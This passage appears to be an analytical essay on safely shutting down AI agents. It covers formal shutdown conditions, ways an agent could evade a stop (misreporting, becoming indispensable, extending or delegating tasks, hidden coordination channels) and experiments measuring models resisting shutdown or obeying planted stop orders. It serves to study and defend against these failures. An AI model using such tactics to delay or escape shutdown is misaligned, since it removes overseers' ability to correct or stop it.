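E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] implies H = 0.

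A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever she should expect to do better by stopping the agent than by letting it continue. She may also ask when she doesn't need to. Carey and Everitt make the agent responsible for her vigilance. It must act so that she is vigilant with probability one.

The third condition is caution:

E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Shutting the agent down must leave the human, on average, no worse off than the neutral level.

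Carey and Everitt call an agent that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable" and prove that it benefits the human. She asks the agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and it does. She therefore does at least as well as if the agent had shut down, so E[U] ≥ E[U₀]. Because the agent is cautious, E[U₀] is at least zero, so E[U] is too.

Vigilance rules out misreporting as a way to avoid a shutdown request, because the expectations in the formula depend on what the agent actually does, including when it lies. If the agent reports "unsafe" whatever the state of the database, an operator who takes the report at face value is not vigilant, and the agent has failed to keep her vigilant.

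Obedience requires an agent to stop as soon as it is asked, so the agent cannot raise the standard of proof after the request. Permission to delay relaxes this requirement whenever stopping would do harm, so much more depends on caution.

The word "shutdown" also leaves some room for delay. Carey and Everitt write that shutdown should ideally include returning control responsibly to the user. If the handover counts as part of shutting down, an obedient agent might still be copying records at 14:09. The firm would then have to decide what counts as a handover instead of what counts as safe.

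### Becoming indispensable

Carey and Everitt point out that an obedient agent overseen by a vigilant human can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that the human has no reason to ask it to stop.

Suppose the database agent is copying the wrong records, and letting it finish is worth −5 to the firm. Because the agent chose the unbroken run, stopping it midway is worth −8. A well-informed operator compares the two and lets it finish. The agent has told her the truth and disobeyed no request, but the firm ends up at −5, which is worse than if it had never started the agent.

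Caution is meant to close this loophole. Here E[U₀] is −8, so a cautious agent could not have chosen the plan. Carey and Everitt proved that, without caution, obedience and vigilance guarantee only that the human does at least as well as she would by shutting the agent down. This guarantee is weak if shutting it down would be a disaster.

San Francisco's technicians were in a similar position when they put off the power outage. They saw that cutting the power could be worse than waiting. The year before, Childs's manager had decided not to confront him about being the only person with access to the network, fearing that he would retaliate by doing less work.

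An agent can also become indispensable without scheming. Conitzer asks how bad it would be if an AI that helps people with many things one day finally worked out how to switch itself off. Caution covers this case too, because the formula depends only on what would happen if the agent stopped, not on why people came to rely on it.

### What an average can hide

Caution is a condition on an average, and a good average can hide some very bad moments. Suppose that stopping a plan yields +1 at 90% of time steps, because the work done so far is already useful, and −8 at the other 10%. If a stop is equally likely at any step, the average is

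0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = +0.1.

The plan passes even though stopping would do serious harm at one step in ten. At those steps, an agent with permission to delay could truthfully give that harm as its reason to continue.

If f is the share of unsafe steps, the average is 1 − 9f, so the plan passes if f is at most about 11%. A more useful agent's plan can include a larger share of unsafe steps and still pass. If stopping at a safe step yielded +10, the plan would pass even if more than half of its steps were unsafe. Carey and Everitt acknowledge a similar trade-off with manipulation. Their conditions would permit an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power, if letting it continue does more good than harm.

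The average also depends on when requests arrive. An operator is more likely to send one when something has gone wrong, which may well be during a delicate operation. If 20% of requests fall within the unsafe 10% of steps, the average drops to 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, and the same plan fails.

Carey and Everitt suggest treating each moment as its own problem, which allows a stricter test that requires caution at every step. The plan fails this test because E[U₀] is −8 at an unsafe step. But the test works only if someone can foresee which steps are unsafe, as when every tenth step is. If each step instead has a 10% chance of being unsafe and nobody can tell in advance which ones will be, the expected value is +0.1 at every step and the plan passes again. To reject it, the firm would also have to limit the chance of serious harm at each step.

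Requiring caution at every step also rules out a lot of honest work. The plan with 20 batches, for example, fails this requirement at 14:03. An agent that met it at every step would have little need for permission to delay, since stopping it would not be expected to do harm. A firm that grants the permission has accepted that some unsafe intervals are part of the task, and it needs a way to tell them from those the agent has manufactured.

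### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

Inspecting the database at 14:03 can show that a hazard is real, but not what caused it. To find the cause, the firm has to compare the agent's plan with other plans that would have done the same job. If they all have an unsafe interval of about the same length, the hazard comes from the task. If another plan using similar resources would have let the operator stop sooner, the agent created the hazard, whether or not it meant to. Under a related rule in international law, a state cannot plead necessity for breaking an obligation if it contributed to the necessity itself.

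Suppose that dividing the database move into batches adds one minute per batch to the three hours of copying. With stop requests equally likely at any time, the agent's options look like this:

| Plan | Total time (minutes) | Longest wait for a safe point (minutes) | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken run | 180 | 180 | 90 |
| 20 batches | 200 | 10 | 5 |
| 60 batches | 240 | 4 | 2 |
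| 180 batches | 360 | 2 | 1 |

Choosing 20 batches over the unbroken run costs 20 minutes and cuts the longest wait by 170. Going from 20 batches to 60 costs another 40 minutes and cuts it by only 6. An agent that picked the unbroken run would need a very good reason, whereas 20 batches is easy to defend. (A plan that kept the old records usable until the very end might beat all four.)

As the table suggests, the firm could often choose a plan that the operator could stop sooner, if it accepted some delay. The test therefore depends on how much delay the firm will accept in exchange for shorter waits. Thorstad calls such sacrifices a "safety tax", and argues that knowing how far agents actually resist shutdown would help to decide whether the tax is worth accepting.

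Lu's code clearly fails the comparison. The lockout was of no use to his employer, so the same software without it would have served the company better. Childs had at least a possible reason. He testified that he was protecting the network, and he had earlier explained that he wanted to stop anyone with physical access to a device from retrieving its settings through password recovery. But according to the California Court of Appeal, experts recommend keeping the settings, or a backup, in memory that survives a power cut, and advise against relying on volatile memory even for sensitive information because the risk of loss is too great. The prosecution added that Childs had not cited security when he made his decisions. The jury convicted him of disrupting or denying computer services, and the court upheld the conviction.

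The prosecution's point is a reason to ask an agent to record, before it starts, which plans it considered and why it rejected them. An agent that first mentions a reason after the stop request had a motive to invent it. A record made at 13:00 is still the agent's own account, but the agent wrote it without knowing when a request would come.

Even a clear result does not establish the agent's motive. The agent may have picked the unbroken run because it is fast or because it is hard to stop. To tell these reasons apart, experimenters could offer it 100 pairs of plans, with the plans in each pair equal in cost and quality but one easier to stop. An agent indifferent to how easily a plan can be stopped should pick the easier one about 50 times. If it did so only 20 times, chance would be a very poor explanation, and the experimenters would have found the bias without sending any stop requests.

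### Who can assess the alternatives?

Only someone who knows which plans were available and what drawbacks each would have had can make the comparison. San Francisco had trouble finding such a person. Childs's manager had told him not to keep settings in volatile memory, but did not know that Childs had put all of them there. The manager also believed that password recovery would let a new administrator in.

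Outsiders disagreed as well. *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case*, an article in the trade publication CIO, objected that the city's court filings portrayed common practices as nefarious. A prosecutor had said that experts saved the settings just in time for the planned outage, but the article pointed out that the city, by its own account, had no access to the routers until two days later.

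In the payment firm, the agent that made the plan may know the alternatives better than anyone. If asked to list them, it could misreport again by leaving out the plan with 20 batches or exaggerating its cost. Carey and Everitt mention AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan as one way to keep a human vigilant. A second agent could look for a plan that the operator can stop sooner. One good example would be enough to challenge the first agent's choice, though a failed search would not show that no such plan exists.

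The assessor also has to compare the agent's options from an early enough point. Suppose the agent deleted the old records at 13:55 to save space. By 14:03 it cannot go back to them, and every remaining option involves a long wait. An assessor who listed the alternatives at 14:03 would conclude that the task itself created the hazard. To see that the agent created it, she would have to compare the plans available before the deletion.

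Caution also requires judgement, because the formula contains the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt concede that designers who could write that function down could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need to give it instructions. They instead suggest methods that encourage an agent to keep its effects small or reversible, which do not require full knowledge of what the human values. Such a method could penalise the agent for deleting the old records at 13:55 even if nobody compared its plan with another.

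## Overlapping commitments that leave no safe moment to stop

The database agent reaches a safe point every ten minutes because it works on one batch at a time. An agent that runs several jobs at once may never reach one, even if every job is short and ends on time. It can stop safely only when it has no open commitments, which are activities it has begun that would do harm if dropped partway. When commitments overlap, there can be at least one open at every moment of the day.

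Suppose the payment firm gives its agent three half-hour jobs that repeat every hour. The agent starts sending refunds on the hour, updating prices at twenty past and archiving old records at twenty to. Each column below covers the ten minutes from the time shown, and a cross marks a job in progress.

| Job | 14:00 | 14:10 | 14:20 | 14:30 | 14:40 | 14:50 | 15:00 | 15:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
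| Refunds | × | × | × | | | | × | × |
| Prices | | | × | × | × | | | |
| Archive | × | | | | × | × | × | |
| Jobs running | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each job is idle for half of every hour, but at least one of the three is always running. If an operator sends a stop request at 14:03 and lets the agent wait until nothing is running, she will wait forever. If she asks at 14:15 what it is waiting for, the agent can truthfully say that the refunds will end at 14:30. If she asks again at 14:35, it can say, also truthfully, that the price update will end at 14:50. If she checks, she will find that both jobs ended when the agent said they would.

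If the same jobs all started on the hour, the agent would have nothing running in the second half of each hour and could stop then. If each job took only 15 minutes, the three would fill at most 45 minutes of every hour, leaving a gap however the firm scheduled them.

### Tasks that start at random

Much of an agent's work arrives when customers or colleagues happen to send it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard model for this called the M/G/∞ queue. In this model, tasks start at random moments, independently of one another, at an average rate r. Their lengths can vary in any way, with an average of m. The infinity sign means that any number of tasks can run at once, so no task waits for another to finish.

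The average number of tasks running is rm. Ten tasks an hour that last an hour each, for example, come to an average of ten at any moment. The actual number varies around this average according to the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, and the chance that it is zero is

P(no task running) = e^(−rm).

From this follows the average length of a busy period, an unbroken stretch with at least one task running. Once the last task ends, the next one starts after 1/r on average. Gaps of average length 1/r therefore alternate with busy periods of average length B, and the gaps take up a share (1/r) / (1/r + B) of all time. That share must equal e^(−rm), which gives

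B = (e^(rm) − 1) / r.

For tasks that last an hour on average, the results are as follows.

| Average number of tasks running | Share of time with none running | Average busy period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.7 hours |
| 2 | 14% | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 5% | 6.4 hours |
| 5 | 0.7% | 29 hours |
| 10 | 0.005% | 2,200 hours |

Raising the load from five tasks to ten makes the average busy period about 75 times as long. At ten tasks, it lasts roughly three months and the gap that follows averages six minutes, so an agent that checked only every 15 minutes might well miss the gap.

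Overlapping commitments can delay shutdown for a long time without the agent intending it. The agent in the model has no stake in continuing to run and simply accepts each task as it arrives, so a long wait is not evidence that an agent is exploiting its permission to delay. But an agent that does have such a stake can exploit the permission just by accepting work readily, which most employers would consider diligent.

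The model's weakest assumption is probably that tasks start at a constant rate. If the firm's customers mostly sleep at night, and the average number of running tasks falls to 0.5, the agent will be free about 61% of the time and will stop that night instead of three months later. But an agent that starts each one-hour task five minutes before the previous one ends is never free, although it has only about 1.1 tasks running on average. If tasks started at random with the same average, it would be free about a third of the time.

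### Draining

The simplest remedy is draining, in which the agent finishes the commitments it has begun and starts no new ones. In the timetable above, an agent that began to drain at 14:03 would finish archiving at 14:10, skip the price update due at 14:20, finish the refunds at 14:30, and then stop.

The difference is much larger in the random case. Suppose ten tasks are running and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of an hour, so that a task that has already run for a long time is no closer to its end than one that has just begun. While k tasks are running, the next one to finish takes 1/k hours on average. With no new tasks, the expected time until all ten have finished is

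1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.9 hours.

If new tasks keep arriving at ten an hour, the agent takes about 2,490 hours on average to get from ten tasks to none. Getting from ten tasks to one takes about 290 of those hours, and getting from one to none takes the other 2,200. When one task is left, a new one is ten times as likely to start as the old one is to end, so the agent usually gets down to one task many times before it reaches none.

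Draining works even better if the tasks have a fixed length. If every task lasts an hour, all those running at the time of the request will end within an hour, however many there are.

The drawback of draining is that the agent turns away work, about 29 tasks in a drain of 2.9 hours. Some of those refusals may cause harm. If a customer reports a stolen card at 14:05, the agent should not start a half-hour investigation, but somebody should still block the card.

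### Readers, writers and running software

Computer scientists met this problem half a century ago in programs that share data. Any number of programs can safely read a record at the same time, but a program that changes the record needs exclusive access, or the others may read a half-changed version. Courtois, Heymans and Parnas (1971), in *Concurrent Control with "Readers" and "Writers"*, gave two solutions. In one, a reader waits only if a writer is already at work. This keeps the readers moving, but a writer may wait forever, because new readers can keep arriving before the old ones leave, a problem called writer starvation. If ten programs are reading, each read takes a second on average and ten more readers arrive every second, the writer can expect to wait about 40 minutes. The calculation for the agent is the same, with the stop request as the writer and hours instead of seconds.

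In their other solution, no new reader may start once a writer is waiting. This is the same rule as draining, and it has the opposite flaw, since a steady stream of writers can keep the readers from starting. An agent has the same weakness if it receives stop requests too freely. Monitoring software that raised a false alarm every three hours would keep an agent with ten one-hour tasks draining for most of the day.

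Read-copy-update, a technique used heavily in the Linux operating system, avoids turning readers away. To change some data, a program prepares a new version alongside the old one and directs all new readers to the new version. It waits for the readers already using the old version to finish, then deletes that version. Later readers do not prolong the wait, however many there are, because they never touch the old data.

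For the payment firm, the equivalent would be to send new work elsewhere while the agent finishes what it has already started. Staff or a simpler program could take the report of the stolen card. If the firm sent the report to a fresh copy of the same agent, the same system would still be running, which matters a great deal if the firm wanted to stop the agent for behaving badly. Read-copy-update also depends on old readers finishing. One that never does can delay the deletion indefinitely, and Linux logs a warning when a reader takes too long.

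Engineers who replace part of a running program face a problem closer to the agent's, because the parts depend on each other. Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The Evolving Philosophers Problem*, treat a system as a set of components that carry out transactions with each other. To replace a component safely, engineers first make it passive, which means it completes the transactions it started and begins no more, but still answers other components. It becomes quiescent, and safe to replace, when no other component is partway through a transaction that needs it or is going to start one. Engineers must therefore also make passive every component that could start such a transaction.

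Kramer and Magee's passive component has to keep answering requests because a transaction elsewhere may need its reply to finish. A draining agent may be in the same position. If a colleague's refund is waiting for the agent to confirm an account number, the agent has to reply even though the request is new to it. The firm also has to stop whatever sends the agent work, such as the timer that starts the price update at 14:20.

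Reaching quiescence can mean halting a large part of a system to replace a small one. In *Tranquility*, Vandewoude and colleagues (2007) proposed a looser condition, also called tranquility. It lets engineers replace a component while other components are in the middle of a transaction, as long as the component either has not yet taken part in that transaction or has nothing left to do in it. This could shorten an agent's busy periods. Suppose a refund takes an hour to go through, but the agent finishes its part in ten minutes and the bank does the rest. If only those ten minutes count as the agent's commitment, an agent that handles ten refunds an hour has fewer than two open on average, and its average busy period falls from 2,200 hours to 26 minutes. However, a component that takes part in an endless series of interleaved transactions may never reach tranquility, and engineers then have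 to fall back on quiescence.

### Getting round a drain

Draining works if old tasks end and everyone can tell them from new ones. The programs that read a shared record don't try to prolong their reads, but an agent with work left to do might try to keep running. It has four obvious ways to prolong a drain or escape it.

The agent can extend a task that is already running. Suppose that each time one of its ten tasks is about to end, the agent has a 90% chance of finding a reason to continue it for another hour on average. Each task then lasts ten times as long, and the expected time until all ten have finished grows from 2.9 hours to 29. To prevent this, the firm can require the agent to register an end time for each commitment before beginning it, in a register that the agent cannot edit afterwards. Once a stop request arrives, only the operator can approve a later time.

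An agent could respond by registering end times much later than it needs. But the register also shows when past commitments ended, so an eight-hour entry for a job that has always taken 30 minutes would look odd. Honest overruns are harder to deal with. If a server fails and half the refunds are unsent at 14:30, the operator has to either extend the delay or interrupt the job. A deadline for the whole delay limits how long such extensions can go on.

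The agent can also describe a new task as part of an old one. Refunds lead to confirmation emails, the emails lead to replies, and a helpful agent answers the replies. If each task leads to s more on average, and the agent counts them all as one commitment, then each original task grows into an average of

1 / (1 − s)

tasks. That is two tasks when s is 0.5 and ten when s is 0.9. When s reaches 1, the expected number is infinite.

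The firm can't forbid all follow-up work, because some of it is necessary. A payment that bounces at 14:20, for example, may need reversing. Kramer and Magee made a similar exception, letting a passive component start a transaction if one already under way cannot finish without it. To separate necessary follow-up work from the rest, the firm can have the agent register an end condition along with the end time, such as every refund on a given list having been sent or cancelled. Reversing the bounced payment helps meet that condition, but sending the confirmation emails does not, so they can be left for someone else. This works less well for open-ended tasks such as "resolve the customer's complaint", because nobody can write a precise end condition for them and an agent would have a lot of freedom in interpreting a vague one.

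A third way to delay shutdown is to take on long commitments before any stop request arrives. During a drain, the agent finishes every commitment that was open when the request came, so an agent that started a week-long series of refunds at 13:00 could honestly keep draining until the following week. Rules that apply only after a request cannot prevent this, which resembles the way an agent can make itself indispensable.

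The firm can keep a register of the agent's commitments and when each is due to end. At any moment, the time left until the latest end is the longest the agent should need to finish its commitments after a stop request. The firm can cap that time at, say, 30 minutes and have the register reject any commitment that would exceed the cap. The agent would then have to divide the week of refunds into short runs. The firm can also track this time daily and notice if it is rising before anyone needs to stop the agent.

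The operator can also cap the number of commitments open at once, but this shortens a drain only modestly. Halving the number of tasks from ten to five cuts the expected drain from 2.9 hours to 2.3. A cap helps more when the agent waits for a natural gap in its work. With tasks arriving at ten an hour, a cap of three reduces the average busy period from 2,200 hours to about 23, provided that the agent turns surplus tasks away. If they wait in a queue instead, the agent has far more work than it can handle and never reaches a gap. The better reason for a cap is that draining may fail, and an operator who then has to cut the agent off will break three commitments instead of ten.

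### Handing work to other agents

Finally, an agent can get round a drain by delegating. At 14:05 the database agent could pass the price update to a second agent, finish its own jobs by 14:30 and truthfully report that it has nothing running. Carey and Everitt's model covers this case because, in it, an agent is shut down only if the agents it has created shut down too. A drain needs the same rule, so that a stop request binds every sub-agent, meaning any agent the first has delegated work to.

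OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025), its public description of how its models should behave, contained such a rule. When a model delegates work, the agreed scope also binds everyone the work is passed on to, and the model must make sure they follow that scope and any later changes to it, "including stop-work requests". The model may not create sub-agents unless its instructions explicitly authorise it. The scope sets out what the model may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the model takes no further action until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI suggests keeping the scope as a structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that the platform can enforce and audit it.

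The latest time applies to a whole assignment, like a registered end time. It doesn't show how many commitments are open at a given moment or when each will end, so a firm that wanted to drain an agent would need a more detailed record. The rule on stop-work requests leaves open whether a sub-agent should halt at once or finish what it has begun. It also makes the delegating model responsible for passing the request on, so it relies on that model's cooperation even if the model is trying to keep its work going.

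OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) dates the principle of an agreed scope to September 2025, and its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to it. OpenAI then reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi reports a new note that models should not get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. That would apply to an agent that hands over its price update to escape a drain. The new version also has a section on actively supporting oversight, correction and attempts at shutdown. Its example of a scope, as described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, is booking a business trip to London within 24 hours and for no more than $4,000. The model may not exceed either limit, even when doing so would serve the user. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully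 live up to the document.

Some of the tools for enforcing such rules from outside already exist. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for software developers, describes a service in which a main agent can create sub-agents, send them messages, wait for them and interrupt them. By default, no more than six sub-agents can run at once. The service reports when each one is created, and a developer can look up which agent ran a given command. Operators have to read these reports carefully, because a "wait" marked as completed does not mean that the sub-agent has finished its task. The limit on sub-agents also doesn't restrict how many commitments each agent can have.

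Even a small team of agents can very rarely be idle all at once. Suppose a main agent and its six sub-agents each start an average of one task per hour, at random times, and each task takes an hour. Each agent is idle 37% of the time, and its average busy period is 1.7 hours. All seven are idle together only 0.09% of the time, and the team's average busy period is about 157 hours. A firm that tested the agents one by one would find that each soon reaches a safe point, and might wrongly conclude that the team does too.

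Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues for testing agents as a team. It recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. Its main example is a July 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI pointed out that these were research systems with reduced safeguards. Still, agents that share such a channel can pass on work without it appearing in the official record of who delegated to whom, and a stop request that follows that record will miss the agents that took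 on the work.

Default settings can cause the same trouble without any secret channel. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, puts no time limit on a sub-agent's run by default, according to the copy of its documentation in openskynet's *subagents.md*. If the main agent stops and nobody passes on the request, a sub-agent without a limit can keep running. Setting a limit fixes this but doesn't ensure a safe stop, which is the purpose of draining, because OpenClaw aborts the run when the time is up, whatever the sub-agent is doing.

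Stop requests become harder to pass on as a chain of delegation grows longer and crosses company boundaries. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to route tasks to whichever agent has the right skills or tools. They warn of a "problem of many hands", in which accountability is difficult to trace and central oversight may not be possible. The payment firm can require its own agents to register their commitments, but it can't require this of a bank's agents. It could let its agent delegate only to outsiders who agree to accept stop requests, or it could treat any task sent outside as an open commitment until the other side confirms that the task has ended. With the second option, how long the firm's agent takes to stop would depend on how quickly the outside company acts.

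## What AI agents do when they are told to stop

Current AI agents usually stop when they are ordered to stop at once. Some keep working, often without giving a reason, and how often this happens depends heavily on the model, the task and the wording of the order. No published experiment appears to have given agents permission to delay, so the evidence about that permission is indirect. The existing experiments do show how much an unfinished task can affect an agent's response when stopping would do no harm.

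### Stop requests inserted into recorded work

Biyani and colleagues ran the most varied of these experiments, ShutdownMod. In each test, a model receives a stop request partway through a recorded work session and responds as if it had done the work so far. The researchers drew 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains difficult command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recordings of developers working with coding agents. They tested seven models with six different stop requests at ten points in every task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

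The agent could stop, defer, reject the request or verify it. If it chose to verify, the test software checked a digital signature, confirmed that the request came from the trusted operator, and let the agent respond again. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the agent deferred, rejected the request or went on issuing commands for its task. By that measure, non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The rates for each model, in per cent, were:

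| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | less than 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

These figures slightly overstate how often the agents stopped. Biyani and colleagues recorded no decision when an agent neither stopped nor did any work, for example because its reply was empty or garbled. This happened in 6% of the Terminal-Bench tests, so agents stopped in only about 90% of them overall, and DeepSeek stopped in 71.5% of its tests.

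Non-compliant agents on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench usually carried on without saying so. Only 17% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench explicitly deferred or rejected the instruction to stop, and most of the rest contained only the next command. On SWE-chat, 70.5% of non-compliant responses were explicit deferrals or rejections. An operator who watched only for refusals would therefore miss most of the non-compliance on the two benchmarks. She would also have no explanation to check, since an agent that silently continues makes no claim about whether stopping is safe.

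Explicit deferrals were very rare. The published breakdown implies that they made up about 0.1% of all responses on SWE-bench and 0.7% on each of the other two collections. The instructions listed deferring as an available action, so this is some evidence against the view that agents will seize on any permission to delay. But the tests gave agents little excuse to delay. Every request told the agent to stop immediately, the instructions did not explain when deferring would be acceptable, and the tests were not designed to make stopping dangerous.

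### The reasons agents gave

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to label the reasons in the non-compliant responses. Two of the labels describe an interest in finishing the work. Under one, the agent says its task comes before the order to stop, and under the other, it says it has nearly finished.

| Collection (% of labelled non-compliant responses) | Put the task first | Claimed to be nearly finished | Doubted the request | Gave no reason |
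|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 12.0 | 14.4 | 7.8 | 52.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 22.0 | 5.4 | 38.6 | 23.9 |
| SWE-chat | 25.8 | 8.0 | 20.7 | 9.1 |

The two task-related reasons make up 26% to 34% of the labelled responses in each collection. Unfinished work may also have influenced some of the agents that gave no reason, but the labels don't show whether it did. No label covers the claim that stopping would cause harm, so the results don't show how often agents made the one claim that permission to delay would encourage them to make.

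Non-compliance also varied with the wording of the request. The six versions were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident that needed the agent's resources, a scheduled shutdown, a notice that the task had been cancelled, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The cancellation notice had the lowest non-compliance in all three collections, between 0.3% and 1.1%. It was the only version from which the agent learned that nobody would use its work. This result fits the explanation that agents continue because they value the remaining work, since a message that makes the work worthless should remove that motive. However, the requests also differed in tone, length and apparent source.

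Some agents treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry, even though it included an instruction to stop. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Operators who give a reason for stopping may therefore need to choose one that does not sound like a deadline for finishing the task.

Agents sometimes failed to comply even after confirming that the request was genuine. These cases made up 60.8% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. The SWE-chat share is high because agents there verified the request in almost three-quarters of all tests. Their non-compliance rate on SWE-chat was lower after a successful check, at about 1.1% compared with 2.0% otherwise. Agents chose whether to check, so this difference does not show that checking made them more likely to comply.

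On SWE-chat, agents that did not comply after a check confirmed the order was genuine chose to defer stopping in 81% of cases. Some of these agents may only have picked the wrong command. In 18.5% of all labelled SWE-chat cases, the agent chose "defer" even though it accepted the order, mentioned no unfinished work and asked for no extra time.

There is limited evidence that agents are more tempted to continue when they are nearly finished. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, and claims to be nearly finished became more common. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, mostly because fewer agents put the task first or claimed to be nearly finished. Agents also became less suspicious of the requests. On SWE-chat, non-compliance hardly changed. The evidence is weaker because Biyani and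 colleagues measured position by counting messages, which is only a rough guide to how much work was left.

### Orders that an agent cannot verify

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks with no way to verify a request. On Terminal-Bench, reported non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen, from 3.9% to 29.1% for Kimi, and from zero to 23% for Fable 5. Part of the increase comes from a scoring change that counted any reply without a decision as non-compliant in these runs. It is fairer to compare how often each model failed to stop for any reason. The last column of the table covers a further experiment, in which stopping was the wrong choice.

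| Model | Did not stop, verification available (%) | Did not stop, no verification (%) | Stopped by a planted request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1 | 23.0 | 1 |

Six of the seven models still did worse without verification, though Qwen's non-compliance rate slightly less than doubled instead of quadrupling. DeepSeek did much better without it, perhaps because verification gave it more ways to produce an invalid reply. Across both benchmarks, 77% of the non-compliant responses in these runs contained no deferral or rejection. The non-compliance rate also rose between the first and last tenths of the recordings, from 2.3% to 10% on SWE-bench and from 14.8% to 22.9% on Terminal-Bench.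 This is better evidence that agents are less willing to stop near the end.

For the planted requests, Biyani and colleagues hid an order to halt in data the agent read as part of its work, such as a spreadsheet or code. Anyone who can edit such a file could stop an agent this way. Gemini, one of the most obedient models when the request was genuine, obeyed the planted order 26 times out of 32. Qwen never obeyed it, but it also ignored almost half the genuine requests. An agent that cannot verify an order therefore has an honest reason to delay, unrelated to the danger of stopping, because it may want to know who sent the order. Designers can remove most of that reason by letting the agent check.

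Results for one model may not apply to another, even one from the same company. In a smaller test of 19 models, which used a plain order to stop and no verification, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44% of 50 SWE-bench tasks and its Opus 5 in none. A small Qwen model failed in 78%. Fifteen of the 19 models failed in 10% or fewer.

### A shutdown notice during a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, designed a better-known experiment. They described an early version in July 2025 and a larger one in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). A model works through a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it receives a warning that its next request will shut down the computer it is running on. It can make the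 request and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and keep going.

In the early version, OpenAI's model o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs. The larger study covered thirteen models and, according to Perez, more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials. Thorstad gives a range of 88% to 95% for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. These rates are far above those that Biyani and colleagues found, but the experiments differ because nobody ordered the model to stop in the basic version of the maths test. The model had a task from the user and a notice that the computer would shut down, and it might reasonably have concluded that the user wanted the answers.

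Resistance fell sharply when the models were told to allow the shutdown. Thorstad reports rates of 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though Grok 4's rate fell only to 72%. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when told that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. In Palisade Research's earlier tests, OpenAI's codex-mini model prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite being told to allow it even with the task incomplete.

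### Do ambiguous instructions explain the result?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment by the company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. The team tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to preserve itself or was unsure which of two conflicting instructions to follow. They counted the model as compliant only if it immediately made the request that triggered the shutdown, and ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

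Gemini complied with shutdown 7% of the time when it had no advance instruction about it. Compliance rose to 84% when it was warned that it might receive a shutdown message and had to comply. It reached 100% when the team then told Gemini that shutdown took precedence over everything else and that complying meant making the next request. Compliance stayed at 100% when they told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same wording produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

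In a further experiment, the team used the original instructions but sent the shutdown order only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is strong evidence that the conflict with the unfinished task caused the resistance in this setting. The experiment also resembles the test for an exploited delay, in which an agent that delays shutdown to keep working stops once it has no work left.

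A participant in a course run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, got similar results in a small replication. In a project write-up published by BlueDot, the participant reported that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's wording. None of these results proves that the true rate is zero. If the runs are independent, seeing no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3% after 100 runs, 0.6% after 500 and 0.3% after 1,000.

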